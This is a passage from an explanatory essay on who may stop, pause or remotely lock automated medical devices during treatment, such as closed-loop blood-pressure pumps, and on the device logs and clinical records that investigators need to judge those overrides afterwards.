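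Many airlines use a similar rule for landings. Either pilot can call for a go-around, abandoning the landing and climbing away, and the pilot flying is expected to carry it out. But the Asiana crash showed that permission isn't enough, and vendor representatives may be even more hesitant than pilots to use it. The hospital would have to write the power to stop into the specialist's approved role and support specialists who used it in good faith.

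This rule can do harm if stopping is dangerous or the stops are usually mistaken. Suppose specialists prevent three serious injuries in 1,000 operations by stopping the device, but also stop it needlessly 30 times. The rule is clearly worthwhile if a pause is almost harmless. But if one in ten needless pauses caused a serious injury, the rule would cause as many serious injuries as it prevented.

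"Stop" should therefore put the device into a safe state that the hospital and vendor have agreed on beforehand, so that a nurse who presses the button doesn't have to work out which option is safer. For a bone mill, this could be a pause with the tool held still. For the blood-pressure pump, it could be the last rate at which the patient was stable.

### The vendor may lock an unsafe device

A third rule would let the vendor lock a device it believes is unsafe so that hospitals cannot use it. The case for this rule is strongest when the vendor discovers a fault before treatment starts. If engineers found overnight that a new version of the planning software sometimes reversed left and right, a lock could protect patients in every hospital the next morning, whereas an email might reach some surgeons only after they had started to operate.

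Limited versions of the rule already exist inside devices. The FDA recommends "entrance criteria", conditions a closed-loop device needs to meet before automatic treatment begins, such as having enough information about the patient. The insulin systems also suspend delivery when glucose is low. In both cases the designers set the conditions in advance, which is different from letting a vendor's employee lock a particular device during treatment.

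Locking a device in the middle of an operation could leave the surgeon with a half-cut bone, and locking a blood-pressure pump might be fatal. A lock would also conflict with the FDA's recommendation that users be able to take over safely when a device is in fallback. A mistaken lock, like the wrong setting in Philips's software, could affect many customers at once.

Vendors may also be tempted to use a remote lock for reasons other than safety, much as iRhythm held back some reports over missing billing or insurance information. A hospital that agrees to a remote lock should have a contract that limits it to safety problems, requires an immediate explanation and forbids its use during treatment. If the vendor discovers a serious fault during an operation, it should call the operating room and let the clinician choose how to finish.

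These rules can be combined because they suit different moments. A vendor's lock is most useful before treatment, when blocking the start usually does little harm. During treatment, letting anyone put the device into its agreed safe state is probably better than requiring the specialist to persuade the surgeon first. The clinician should then decide whether to resume, because that depends on the patient. If a device cannot pause safely, the clinician should also decide whether to stop it.

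### The records needed to judge an override

The patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether an override was right. A patient may recover despite a bad decision, and a successful override may leave no sign that anything would have gone wrong. Investigators need to know what the device was doing, what each person could see and what would probably have happened if nobody had overridden the device.

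In the final draft of its amendment to the closed-loop standard, IEC (2020) requires devices to be able to log certain values. For the blood-pressure pump, these would include the target pressure, the dose the software ordered or the pump delivered, the pressure reading, and any other patient measurement the software used. The manufacturer must base the log's level of detail and length on the hazards it has identified.

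The FDA recommends considering a fuller record that includes mode changes, on-screen entries and the number of times clinicians intervened. This would help investigators tell whether an anaesthetist chose a fixed rate or the pump switched to one because of a fault.

Even a complete device log could mislead investigators. In the worked example, the sensor was reading too low, so the log would show low blood pressure and appear to show the pump correctly increasing the dose. The anaesthetist's decision to reduce it would look like a mistake. Investigators would need a separate measurement, such as a reading from a cuff on the patient's arm, to see that the anaesthetist was right.

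No single party is likely to have everything, so the hospital and vendor could agree on a division like this:

| Record | What it would show | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Device log, with software version | Readings, doses, modes and entries on the screen | Vendor and hospital |
| Clinical record | Independent measurements, drugs given by hand and the patient's condition | Hospital |
| Remote session and call records | What vendor staff could see, when they called and what they said | Vendor, with a copy for the hospital |
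| Note of the override | Who acted, why, who disagreed and who decided to resume | Hospital, with the device details sent to the vendor |

The clocks also have to match. The remote monitor's correction in the example came 10 seconds too late. If the monitoring centre's clock differed from the pump's by 20 seconds, investigators couldn't tell whether the warning had arrived in time.

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling explain its logging features and who has access to them, but this doesn't guarantee that the hospital will get a copy of the log. The contract should let the hospital export the full log in a readable form without asking the vendor's permission. After an injury, the hospital should export the log before anyone repairs, updates or resets the device, preferably with the vendor present.

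Hospitals should also record the warnings that clinicians reject, including false alarms. If they keep only the cases that ended in injury, every rejected warning will seem to have been correct. A surgeon who rejected 20 false alarms before rejecting a correct warning may need a more reliable warning system more than a reprimand.
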